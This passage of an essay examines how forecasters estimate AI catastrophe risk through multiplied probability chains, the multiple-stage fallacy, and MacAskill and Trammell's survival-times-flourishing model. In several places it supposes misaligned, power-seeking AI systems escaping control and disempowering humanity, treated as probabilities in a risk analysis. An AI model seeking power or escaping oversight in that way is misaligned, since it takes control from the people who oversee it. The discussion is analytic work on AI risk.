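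The 16 percent for running costs depends heavily on an estimate of how much computation a brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and judged computers in 2023 to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve by at most a factor of about 100 within 15 years. Takahashi's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁶ calculations a second, is 10,000 to 100,000 times lower, which would remove most or all of the shortfall in cost-efficiency. AI systems also may not need to match the brain's computation. For tasks they can already do, they often cost far less than $25 per hour of human work replaced.

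If AGI needs little computation, it will be cheap to run and need fewer chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed around 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. So most futures that pass the cost step should be ones where AGI needs little computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised their estimate for chips and power to 46 percent to reflect the earlier steps, but that still implies that production fails to keep up in more than half of the futures where AGI is already cheap.

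The chance of derailment depends on how long AGI takes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reason that a severe depression happens about once in 200 years, so there is a 10 percent chance of one in 20 years. They give it perhaps a 50 percent chance of delaying AGI past 2043, which makes the chance of derailment by depression 5 percent. If AGI needed only five more years, there would be a quarter as much time for derailment, and at constant rates the chance of avoiding all five kinds would rise from 38 to 78 percent. The 78 percent is probably too high, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect war and regulation to become more likely as AGI approaches.

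Making the first three steps certain raises the product from 0.4 to 10.4 percent, and also using the shorter period for derailment raises it to about 22 percent. This doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, since its deadline is 16 years away. AI could outperform every scientist and programmer by 2030, and people could still do most physical work in 2043 because good robots remained expensive. Transformative AGI would then not have arrived by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' definition.

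### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. He first called this the "conjunction fallacy fallacy", because people commit it while trying to avoid the conjunction fallacy. His main example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for the 2016 US presidential election. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, which makes 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6 percent.

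By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent. Yudkowsky objects that Silver's estimates for the last two stages should have assumed Trump had already passed the first four. He doesn't claim that 2 percent was an absurd figure in August.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose Trump has a one-third chance of being a strong candidate, who passes each stage with 90 percent probability, and a two-thirds chance of being a weak one, who passes each with 30 percent probability. His chance of passing the first stage is (90 + 30 + 30) / 3 = 50 percent, as Silver thought. But each success makes it more likely that Trump is strong, so his chance of passing the next stage rises. The stage names come from *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the website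 Arbital.

| Stage | Product with 50% at every stage | Chance of passing, given earlier successes | Product with those chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Heightened scrutiny | 25% | 66% | 33% |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | 12.5% | 79% | 26% |
| Winnowing | 6.3% | 86% | 22% |
| Delegate accumulation | 3.1% | 89% | 20% |
| Endgame | 1.6% | 90% | 18% |

The two forecasters agree about the first stage, but their probabilities for the nomination differ by a factor of eleven. In the model, if Trump passes the first four stages, he has a 79 percent chance of passing the last two, which is close to the markets' estimate. The same strength as a candidate affects his chances at every stage. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should condition on earlier successes don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.

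Another error is to treat a step as necessary when it isn't. Silver's final stage, "Endgame", was a fight at the party convention. As Arbital notes, Trump won enough delegates beforehand, so the fight never took place. Leaving out that stage would have doubled Silver's estimate.

The last error comes from people's reluctance to give very high or very low probabilities. Someone who won't go above 95 percent for anything can give at most a 36 percent chance to a sequence of 20 events, even if all 20 are practically certain. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* points out that even with a ceiling of 99 percent, ten superfluous steps lower the result by about a tenth. Sceptics therefore have a motive to add steps. The markets' 74 percent for Trump corresponded to something like 90 percent for one of the remaining stages and 80 percent for the other. Yudkowsky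 thinks forecasters would have called those numbers overconfident if the markets hadn't existed.

Silver later accepted some of the criticism. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he said that the early forecasts were overconfident "educated guesses" without a statistical model behind them. He also said that it's hard to judge a probability from one event, and warned against overcorrecting, as he had done himself. In the previous election he had criticised experts for dismissing the candidate Herman Cain, who dropped out a month later, and he then "over-learned" the lesson when Trump ran.

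### Replies to the charge

Yudkowsky also called the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics would work a "ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his estimates had been conditional. For instance, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He thought there was one main path from freezing to revival and that the alternatives added very little to the odds.

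Kaufman concedes that it's hard to imagine earlier surprises vividly enough, and considers this a reason to trust such estimates less. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gives an example. Kaufman estimates only about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and storage go well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large, successful industry. That would lower most of the later risks, including the risk that nobody develops the technology for revival. Nobody can trace such effects properly through about 30 steps.

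Kaufman defends the method on the grounds that it works elsewhere. Businesses estimate how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the share who get through each step, and this works better than guessing the total. But a business can measure each share from thousands of visitors, and no comparable data exist for transitions to AGI. A closer parallel is geopolitical forecasting, where some successful forecasters report using chains of about four steps. One of them suggests that chains help because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and each added step corrects for this by lowering the estimate. Experiments have tested how listing the parts of an event changes people's estimates, which is relevant to whether this correction goes too far.

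Carlsmith expected the objection and admits that a chain can mislead in all three ways. He replies that a short chain has a less obvious version of the same problem, because someone who estimates "AI disempowers humanity" in one step may forget how many separate things have to happen. To check his result, he rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six and got 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 5 percent again. He concedes that this is weak evidence, because he had spent so long thinking in terms of six premises.

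In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post in which Carlsmith asked for feedback, Rob Bensinger objected that the 5 percent estimate means being 95 percent confident that no such catastrophe will happen. That seemed far too confident to Bensinger, who thought the world already looked like it was heading for one. Carlsmith answered that a detailed prediction needs more support than its denial. If someone has been wrong in 99 of 100 predictions, it's reasonable to doubt the next one, even though the world would look the same today if that one were right. Carlsmith also suspected that most critics disagree with the numbers for particular premises and would get a higher answer even with the same method.

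Another, stronger criticism in the same discussion is that when many people are competently trying to make something happen, the main uncertainty is how hard and how effectively they are trying, which affects every step at once. The commenter thinks forecasters do better to estimate that common cause directly, much as the model above estimates how strong a candidate Trump is.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the objection themselves, admitting that any ten probabilities multiplied together are "almost fated" to give a low result. They ask whether they missed other paths, and answer that their steps are general enough to cover almost any kind of AGI. They also ask whether they failed to condition properly, and answer that conditioning changed many of their numbers. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's, and would face more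 danger from war and engineered pandemics but less from natural ones.

The reply about other paths is fairly strong, since nearly any AI that does most human work would need algorithms, computers and some kind of robot. The reply about conditioning is weaker because it leaves out timing. Each estimate is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding by 2043, but it doesn't distinguish success in 2027 from success in 2042, and the later steps are much easier after an early success.

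### Adding the missing branches

Carlsmith agrees that catastrophe could come without all six premises being true, so he calls the product of their probabilities a lower bound. Scientists might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Someone might deploy one by accident. A system that doesn't meet the APS definition might seek power anyway. He guessed that such routes added one or two percentage points, and later wrote in the comments that he did not think they made up more than about half the risk.

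The chain becomes a partition if we also follow what happens when each premise fails. Each future then belongs to exactly one row in the table below, depending on which premise, if any, is the first to be false. The probabilities of the rows follow from Carlsmith's numbers. The chances of catastrophe by another route are invented, except for the zero in the row where one of the last three premises fails, because Carlsmith thinks all three would be true in practically any catastrophe of this kind.

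| First premise to fail | Share of futures | Chance of catastrophe in those futures | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems possible and affordable | 35% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 13% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 31.2% | 3% | 0.9% |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 15.7% | 0% | 0% |
| None | 5.1% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 6.8% |

The extra 1.7 points are consistent with Carlsmith's first guess. For the other routes to make up half of the total risk, futures where one of the first three premises fails would need an average 6.5 percent chance of catastrophe. People can discuss whether that figure is plausible, but multiplying the six premises doesn't address it.

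Carlsmith's estimate covers only AI systems that seek power. A wider partition needs a place for futures in which humans lose their influence gradually and without any such attempt. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper from October, provide one by splitting futures according to whether AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. They count three outcomes as existential, namely extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and the permanent loss of human influence. If E means that at least one of these happens and C means that the catastrophe happens, then

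P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E and not C).

The last term covers gradual disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of the probabilities. For illustration, suppose a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening and a 30 percent chance of being existential if it does, which gives a 3 percent chance of an existential catastrophe. If the other 90 percent of futures have a 4 percent chance of gradual and permanent disempowerment, they add 3.6 percentage points. Considering only sudden disasters would miss more than half of the 6.6 percent total.

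The chance of avoiding all three existential outcomes depends on how much they overlap. Suppose that after a catastrophe humanity has a 95 percent chance of avoiding extinction, an 85 percent chance of avoiding permanent collapse and a 75 percent chance of keeping its influence. Multiplying these gives a 61 percent chance of avoiding all three, but only if the outcomes are independent. If every future with one of the first two disasters also involves losing influence, the chance is 75 percent. If no future contains more than one of the three, it is 55 percent.

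Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against judging safety measures by a single branch. Suppose that 10 futures in every 100 contain a catastrophe and that humanity recovers in 7 of them. A new safeguard prevents 5 of the 7 recoverable catastrophes and 1 of the 3 permanent ones. Humanity recovers from 2 of the remaining 4, so the chance of recovery after a catastrophe falls from 70 to 50 percent, even though the risk of a permanent catastrophe falls from 3 to 2 percent.

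Adding branches can also push an estimate too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a forum post, describes the opposite of the error Yudkowsky identified: listing many alternative routes to an event and slightly overestimating the probability of each. Ten independent routes with a 1 percent chance each make the event about 10 percent likely. A forecaster unwilling to assign any route less than 5 percent would get at least 40 percent.

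### What must go right

The same reluctance to give extreme probabilities means that an estimate can depend on whether the forecaster lists what must go wrong or what must go right. Carlsmith tested this by reversing the three-premise version of his argument. Humanity is safe if nobody can affordably build APS systems, which has a 35 percent chance. If they can, there is a 65 percent chance that safe systems aren't much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. If they are, there is still an 80 percent chance that the dangerous ones don't cause an existential catastrophe. The total chance of safety is

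0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 = 95 percent.

That matches the original 5 percent risk because each number is 100 percent minus the corresponding one in the first version. Carlsmith changed only the wording of the questions, so a consistent forecaster has to arrive at the same risk.

The result is very different if the forecaster instead estimates the chance that everything goes right. Suppose lasting safety takes four successes. Developers find a method for building powerful systems that don't seek power (70 percent), everyone who could deploy a powerful system uses the method (60 percent), the method keeps working as systems improve (70 percent), and people catch the failures that slip through (80 percent). The product is 24 percent, which leaves a 76 percent risk of disaster. That is about 15 times the risk from Carlsmith's chain, even though each success is more likely than not.

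Both chains can be correct. If 5 percent of futures follow the path to disaster and 24 percent follow the path to safety, the other 71 percent follow neither. In some of these, careless companies release misaligned systems that are too weak to do much harm. In others, governments ban the most dangerous systems before anyone solves alignment, and the ban may or may not last. Carlsmith's chain counts all of these futures as safe, apart from his allowance of a percentage point or two, while the second chain counts them all as disasters.

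The choice of default therefore matters more than any single step. The total risk is about 9 percent if futures on neither path have a 5 percent chance of ending in disaster, and about 41 percent if they have a 50 percent chance. Bensinger and Carlsmith disagree partly about these futures, but multiplying either chain doesn't require a forecaster to consider them.

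## Splitting future value into survival and quality

In Carlsmith's chain, a future is safe if AI systems don't permanently disempower humanity, even if people then achieve little of value. To estimate how well things will go, a forecaster also needs to know how good safe futures are. In the Forethought supplement to *Better Futures*, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell separate *Surviving* (S), the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from *Flourishing* (F), the expected value of the future if that loss doesn't happen. They multiply the two and conclude that raising F deserves roughly as much effort as raising S.

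### From expected value to S × F

MacAskill and Trammell define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. They divide the expected value of an action into its effects up to 2100 and those afterwards. Adding these assumes that events in one period don't change how much events in the other are worth. They accept *longtermism*, roughly the view that the best thing anyone can do now must be close to the best thing for the long-run future, so they consider only the effects after 2100.

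The next step splits this later value by whether humanity survives the century:

EV(future) = P(survive) × EV(future | survive) + P(not survive) × EV(future | not survive).

This holds for any definition of "survive". MacAskill and Trammell simplify the model by giving the extinction of all life from Earth a value of 0 and saying that humanity fails to survive if something has locked it into a zero-value future by 2100. The second half of the sum is then 0.

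A civilisation that gets through this century could still die out in a later one. If nearly all value lies in the distant future, such a civilisation is also worth about 0, which leaves three factors:

EV(future) ≈ P(survive this century) × P(survive later | survive this century) × EV(future | survive both).

"Later" means roughly the next billion years. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody today can affect the middle factor. They can then leave it out, because multiplying every option's value by the same number doesn't change which option is best. This leaves S × F.

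A high risk in later centuries reduces the value of raising S and the value of raising F in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison. This answers the objection that getting through one century achieves little unless civilisation then becomes safe for good. The later risk would matter to the comparison if people could reduce it, but MacAskill and Trammell think such work would mostly resemble work on F, such as helping societies make better decisions. Settling other planets is a possible exception, since it might protect civilisation for a very long time without making it any wiser.

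### Why survival had to be redefined

If failing to survive meant a future worth exactly zero, very few disasters would count as failures to survive. Misaligned AI systems that took over the world would probably still produce something slightly valuable, or leave a few people living comfortably. Most work to prevent AI takeover would then count as work on F, and the model could no longer be used to compare preventing takeover with improving the quality of the future.

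MacAskill and Trammell therefore say that humanity fails to survive if something essentially guarantees a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100 percent. They think this matches how people use the term "existential catastrophe". The second half of the original sum is no longer exactly zero, but it is tiny. If S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent, futures without survival add at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 percent of the value of the best feasible future, while futures with survival add 8 percent.

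The threshold puts some similar futures on opposite sides. An AI takeover worth 0.05 percent counts as a failure to survive, but one worth 0.5 percent counts as survival with a very poor result, and the same goes for coups by humans. A future full of suffering, worth minus 5 percent, also counts as survival because its value isn't close to zero. MacAskill and Trammell admit that this can be unintuitive. They considered splitting futures by whether humans are in control, but found that line very blurry. Futures without human control also needn't be worth about zero, and MacAskill and Trammell think some people should be trying to improve them.

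### The best feasible future

A *best feasible future* is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well a forecaster thinks things could go, so the forecaster sees a 1 in 10,000 chance of something better. A best feasible future has a value of 1, or 100 percent, though a few futures could have a higher value.

F can go up on bad news because this yardstick depends on the forecaster's beliefs. Suppose a forecaster values the best feasible future at 1,000 units and the average future given survival at 100, so F is 10 percent. The forecaster then learns of physical limits that reduce the best feasible future to 500 units and the average to 75. F rises to 15 percent, although the forecaster now expects a worse future. MacAskill and Trammell avoid this by keeping the yardstick fixed when they compare F before and after new evidence.

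A low F can also sound bleaker than it is. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the *Better Futures* essays with MacAskill, wrote in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026 that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one could still be wildly better than the world today, and that its joys would be real.

Whether F is low is the most important empirical and moral question in the model. MacAskill and Moorhouse say F could be high if a wide range of futures were nearly as good as the best, if most people came to aim at what is truly good, or if the people with that aim could get most of what they wanted by trading with everyone else. They doubt all three, partly because they see a future's value as the product of many factors, any of which could go wrong.

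In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) reject the view that almost every future is either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible. That view would support Bostrom's "maxipok" principle of concentrating on reducing existential risk. One of their reasons for rejecting this view is that different groups may divide up the universe's resources. If only some groups use their share well, the result falls somewhere in between.

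### Which factor has more room to improve

MacAskill and Trammell illustrate the model with S at 80 percent and F at 10 percent, which makes the future worth 8 percent of the best feasible one. Eliminating all risk to survival would increase that value to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Raising F to 100 percent would increase the value to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent would be as good as eliminating the risk.

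Since nobody can do either of these completely, small changes matter more. MacAskill and Trammell measure them in two ways:

| Change | Value of the future | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% × 10% = 8% | |
| S rises by one point | 81% × 10% = 8.1% | 0.1 |
| F rises by one point | 80% × 11% = 8.8% | 0.8 |
| The risk, 1 − S, shrinks by 1 percent | 80.2% × 10% = 8.02% | 0.02 |
| The shortfall, 1 − F, shrinks by 1 percent | 80% × 10.9% = 8.72% | 0.72 |

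One point on F is worth 8 times as much as one point on S, because the ratio is simply S/F. A 1 percent cut in the shortfall is worth 36 times as much as a 1 percent cut in the risk. The shortfall is 90 points and the risk only 20, so 1 percent of the shortfall is a bigger change. In general, this ratio is

[S / (1 − S)] ÷ [F / (1 − F)],

which is the odds of surviving divided by the odds that correspond to F. Here it is 4 divided by 1/9.

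MacAskill and Trammell prefer the proportional measure because it fits a common way of comparing problems, which multiplies a problem's scale by its tractability (how easily extra effort makes progress on it) and its neglectedness. Neither 8 nor 36 reflects difficulty, so anyone who uses the 36 also has to ask how hard it is to remove 1 percent of each problem, rather than gain one point.

They give three other pairs of estimates that they consider reasonable. The table also includes the original example and shows gains as a share of the best feasible future. The gains printed in the last row of their table are 100 times too large, but the ratio is correct.

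| S | F | Gain from cutting the risk by 1 percent | Gain from cutting the shortfall by 1 percent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 |

The ratio varies mainly because the gain from work on survival varies. Between the first and last rows, the gain from cutting the risk falls by a factor of 1,750, while the gain from cutting the shortfall only triples. Work to prevent a catastrophe achieves almost nothing when there is hardly any risk and the surviving futures are poor.

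MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher end and settle on a ratio of around 100. MacAskill adds that giving some weight to extreme ratios could push the expected ratio above a forecaster's median estimate, but averaging ratios exaggerates this effect. A forecaster who thinks the first and last rows are equally likely would get an average ratio of about 4,900. But the average gain is 0.0065 from cutting the shortfall and 0.00088 from cutting the risk, so the shortfall is only about 7.5 times as important.

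Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger who works at Forethought, describes the future differently in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*. The essay assumes a 10 percent chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 10 percent chance of a near-best future. Any other future in which humanity survives is worth 1 percent as much. F is then 10.9 percent, and eliminating the extinction risk would be as good as raising the chance of a near-best future by about 1.2 percentage points. Bentham's Bulldog puts the figure at 1.9, but the argument holds as long as the figure is small.

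### How much risk would reverse the argument

In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the post that announced the series, MacAskill says the argument doesn't work for people who think catastrophe is very likely. One commenter replied that a risk of disaster below 10 percent isn't credible, and that the longer people study AI alignment, the more pessimistic they become. Others doubted this pattern and pointed out that people who find the arguments for disaster unconvincing have little reason to enter the field or publicise their views. MacAskill explained in a comment on another copy of the post that the example assumes a 20 percent risk, a little above MacAskill's own estimate.

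The two problems are equally large, with a ratio of 1, when S equals F. If F is 10 percent, only a risk above 90 percent would reverse the comparison, and a forecaster who sees a 50 percent risk still gets a ratio of 9. Raising F has a larger effect. With S at 80 percent, the ratio falls from 36 to 4 as F goes from 10 to 50 percent, and survival becomes the larger problem if F is above 80 percent.

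### What a prevented catastrophe reveals

F is an average over very different worlds, and the worlds where people prevent a catastrophe may be unusually bad ones. MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, F is 19 percent and the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent. If it is badly run, F is 1 percent and the risk is 38 percent. On average, F is 10 percent and the risk is 20 percent, as before.

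Of 1,000 such worlds, 10 of the 500 well run ones and 190 of the 500 badly run ones head for catastrophe. Someone who learns that their work prevented a catastrophe should therefore be 190/200 = 95 percent confident that they live in a badly run world. Since a badly run world's future is worth 1 percent and a well run world's is worth 19 percent, the expected value of the future they saved is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 percent. That is about a fifth of the 10 percent average across all the worlds, which they might have assumed.

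The drop is actually a little larger, because the model defines F as the value of the future given survival. The average should therefore cover only the 800 worlds that survive without help, of which 490 are well run. That makes F about 12 percent, so a prevented catastrophe is worth less than a sixth of what the simple product implies. Cutting the shortfall by 1 percent in both kinds of world would be worth about 185 times as much as cutting the risk by 1 percent in both, compared with 36 times in the original example.

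This assumes that people prevent catastrophes in proportion to how often they threaten each kind of world. The 10 well-run worlds account for as much of the value saved as the 190 badly run ones, because each well-run world is worth 19 times as much as a badly run one. Preventing a catastrophe that could strike even a careful, well-governed society might therefore be worth far more than 1.9 percent.

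A world that has just escaped one catastrophe is probably also more likely to suffer another, which undermines the assumption that people's actions don't affect the chance of surviving later centuries. This again makes work on survival less valuable. MacAskill and Trammell see no strong reason to think that S is unusually low in worlds where someone succeeds in raising F.

MacAskill and Trammell also give an argument in the other direction. Nobody knows how much capability the best possible algorithms could get out of a given amount of computation. If they could get a great deal, AI would reach dangerous abilities faster, which would raise the risk of takeover, but each unit of computation could also produce more value, which would make a surviving future worth more. For illustration, suppose that high and low efficiency are equally likely. With high efficiency, the risk is 30 percent and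 a surviving future is worth 15 units. With low efficiency, the risk is 10 percent and a surviving future is worth 5 units. Someone who prevents a catastrophe should then be 75 percent confident that efficiency is high, so the future they saved is worth 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 5 = 12.5 units on average, compared with the 10 units they might have assumed. MacAskill and Trammell think this effect is weaker because it is unclear how closely efficiency is connected to either risk or value, but they call the matter debatable.

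A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* suggested that competition is a more important reason to expect high risk and high value to go together. Competition between scientists, companies and countries has driven much of human progress, but it also makes AI development more dangerous. A world under a single all-powerful government might be more likely to survive but less likely to flourish. MacAskill accepted the historical claim, with caveats, but replied that it is unclear how far it applies to the future. He added that today's decentralised world isn't obviously going well if we count how it treats animals.

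The sign of the correlation therefore depends on why risk is high. If the cause is incompetence, the worlds people save are worth less than average, but if it is rapid progress or vigorous competition, they could be worth more. MacAskill and Trammell's two-state example includes only the first kind of cause.

### Futures worse than nothing

The model assumes that F is positive, so raising S is good. In a comment on MacAskill's post, JackM pointed out that survival could be bad, for example if humanity created vast numbers of suffering digital minds or never solved the suffering of wild animals. On this view, improving the future is a safer aim because it is good whether or not the future is positive by default.

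Another commenter, Ben West, replied that this is harder in practice because specific attempts to improve the future can backfire. For example, giving digital minds rights could protect them from abuse, but they might so outnumber humans that humans would immediately lose power. West thought preventing extinction seemed like one of the more dependable things anyone could do.

MacAskill agreed with both points but doubted that wild animals matter much to the total. The sun gives off about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Digital minds could use far more of that energy than animals could, so wild animals would probably be a tiny share of the future population.

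MacAskill also noted that the correlation argument makes the problem worse, because worlds that need saving are more likely to turn out badly. If badly run worlds in the two-state example are worth minus 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the average over both states is 8.5 percent. But preventing a catastrophe saves a future worth 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × 19 = −0.95 percent on average. Work on survival would then do harm on balance, even though the future as a whole was worth having. Survival work breaks even when badly run worlds are worth minus 1 percent, so the result depends on whether those worlds are slightly good or slightly bad, which is extremely hard to know.

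In the April 2026 discussion, one participant argued that people will change so much after advanced AI that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. Moorhouse replied that the essays had left negative futures aside to keep the argument focused, and did not treat them as very unlikely. Someone could also consistently be optimistic, for example because they trust future societies to work out what is valuable, or because they need only their own part of the universe to go well and the rest to avoid atrocities.

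Priorities also depend on how much weight suffering gets relative to happiness. In draft work, MacAskill personally estimates that suffering deserves about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. MacAskill still suspects that making good futures better is generally more important than preventing astronomical suffering, because people seem more likely to miss opportunities to create good things than to create terrible ones. A forecaster who gave suffering 1,000 times as much weight as happiness would probably disagree.

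### Other civilisations

The model measures the difference that life from Earth makes, and that life could still achieve something after human extinction. If a pandemic killed every human but spared other species, MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. This possibility raises S.

They also think there is perhaps an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. This lowers F, because some of what humanity achieves would only replace what the aliens would have done. For example, suppose that without aliens the best feasible future is worth 100 and the expected one 10. Suppose also that aliens would use half of the resources that humanity would otherwise use, that each side would get half of those contested resources, and that aliens would use their share just as well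 as humanity is expected to use its own.

In the expected future, humanity uses 75 percent of the resources and aliens use 25 percent, for a total value of 10. Without humanity, the aliens would have used 50 percent and produced 5, so humanity adds 5. In the best future, humanity produces 75 and the aliens 2.5, for a total of 77.5, so humanity adds 72.5. F is therefore 5/72.5 = 6.9 percent instead of 10 percent. MacAskill and Trammell's formula gives 7.7 percent because it subtracts the value the aliens lose but not the contested resources that humanity gives up to them. Aliens lower F in both calculations, as MacAskill and Trammell conclude.

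Aliens also complicate the definition of survival. A worthless AI that spread through space would take resources from aliens who might have used them well. Its effect would be clearly negative rather than close to zero, so the AI takeover would count as survival. MacAskill and Trammell don't want to make the case for F by reclassifying the prevention of AI takeover as work on F, so they suggest measuring value from a different baseline when comparing the two. That baseline is a takeover by AI systems that spread, have no experiences and pursue a worthless goal such as making paperclips.

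### Work that moves both factors

Much of what people do about AI changes both S and F. If a policy raised S from 80 to 82 percent and F from 10 to 11 percent, the future would be worth 9.02 percent instead of 8. The change in S alone accounts for 0.2 of the 1.02-point gain, the change in F alone for 0.8, and the two together for the other 0.02. With these numbers, a side effect on F can matter more than the intended effect on S.

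Measures that make survival more likely by concentrating power could also lower the quality of the future. Suppose that putting all advanced AI under one authority raised S, the chance of survival, from 80 to 85 percent. The whole gain would disappear if F, the quality of the future given survival, fell from 10 to 9.4 percent, because 0.80 × 0.10 and 0.85 × 0.094 are both about 0.08. Nobody can estimate F anywhere near that precisely, so someone who accepts the model can't assume that a measure is good just because it reduces existential risk.

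Other work could raise both the chance of survival and the quality of the future. One commenter on MacAskill's post sees aligning AI as the key to both. MacAskill and Trammell suggest choosing an AI's values so that the future would still be good if the AI escaped control and disempowered humanity, and so that the AI would help society find its own way to a good future if it didn't.

Pausing AI development is a harder case. In the April 2026 discussion, one participant argued for pausing at once and using the time to make AI better at philosophy and to spread concern about the quality of the future. Another preferred an international pause two years later, which they thought might be ten times as useful because more capable AI could help with the work. The first replied that AI may improve more slowly at philosophy and long-term strategy than at science or manipulation, because there is less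 training data and feedback is slower. AI might therefore be speeding up the wrong things by the time of the later pause. They also disagreed about whether an early pause would set a useful precedent, or discredit the idea of pausing if nothing concrete came of it.

### Whether anyone can raise F

MacAskill and Trammell say that if the case for working on F fails, the reason is probably tractability. The model shows how much a higher F would be worth, but not whether anyone knows how to raise it.

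MacAskill and Trammell's argument that F is more neglected also counts against its tractability. The US government values a reduction in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies. They expect some of this hidden demand to turn into money and political attention as the dangers become clearer. They see no comparable demand for using distant galaxies well, so they guess that F is 10 to 100 times as neglected as S. But it may be much easier to act on a wish people already have than to make them care about something new, and some may resist, for example by opposing welfare rights for AI systems out of self-interest.

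The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned how much people's demand for survival will reduce existential risk. MacAskill had written that high existential risk would require a major failure of rationality, since most people badly want to live. Shah replied that such failures are normal whenever a problem calls for foresight, and that people spend more on their local sports teams than on ageing research. MacAskill thought the comparison was weak because people fear dying in the next ten years far more than dying of old age. If Shah is right, work on survival will stay more neglected than MacAskill and Trammell expect.

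Work on F also has fewer technical fixes that one organisation can carry out alone. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, and a company can invest in alignment research, but rules for AI rights or for claims in deep space need laws, and often international agreement. Some of these problems will also arise only after AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. By then AI systems could do much of the work, and earlier efforts might be irrelevant or have unpredictable effects.

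Time is another difficulty. According to the supplement, published in August 2025, work in the most neglected of these areas looks better if AGI is at least three years away, because new fields take years to produce results. In November 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project shortened their timelines, and they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, a field that started from almost nothing in 2025 may not have enough time.

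MacAskill and Trammell argue that tractability varies less than people think. Suppose that doubling the effort on a typical problem solves 10 percent of it. A doubling would solve only 1 percent of a problem ten times less tractable, so solving 10 percent would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort. If a problem were ten times more tractable than the typical one, a single doubling would solve all of it. Important, neglected problems of that kind must be rare, so most problems that seem at all tractable should differ in tractability by at most about a hundredfold. The argument doesn't apply if a problem can't be solved at all, but MacAskill and Trammell see no sign of that here.

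MacAskill and Trammell give more weight to history. A decade earlier, there was almost nowhere to work on the risk of AI takeover, and they were very sceptical that anyone could make progress on it. Now there are dozens of organisations. They recommend the same approach for F, starting with small versions of the problems, such as which values to give current AI systems and who may mine asteroids. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether the work on AI safety has really made anyone safer. The question is fair, because the growth they describe shows that a field can attract money and talent, but not that it has reduced the risk.

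Even if people succeed in raising F, the effects might not last. Bentham's Bulldog compares the problem to cavemen trying to improve the distant future, when nothing they did could have made a predictable difference. Extinction doesn't raise this difficulty because it is permanent. The reply, which MacAskill and Assadi also make, is that values and institutions may be locked in this century. Digital rulers need never die, and AI could enforce a plan for a very long time. But with lock-in, people trying to raise F would still have to predict which arrangements will turn out better, perhaps millions of years later.

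In April, a participant called Rafael agreed that the best futures are a narrow target, but asked Moorhouse why anyone should aim at something they will probably miss when steadily improving the likely futures might be more dependable. In the model, the two approaches can have the same effect. If F is 10 percent, making every surviving future one point better raises it to 11 percent, and so does moving 1.1 percent of surviving futures from average to best feasible. Moorhouse accepted that maximising the chance of a great future could be harmful, for example if it meant centralising power and hoping that whoever held it chose well. Moorhouse treats aiming for the best futures as a rule of thumb, and hopes that both approaches recommend similar actions, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power.

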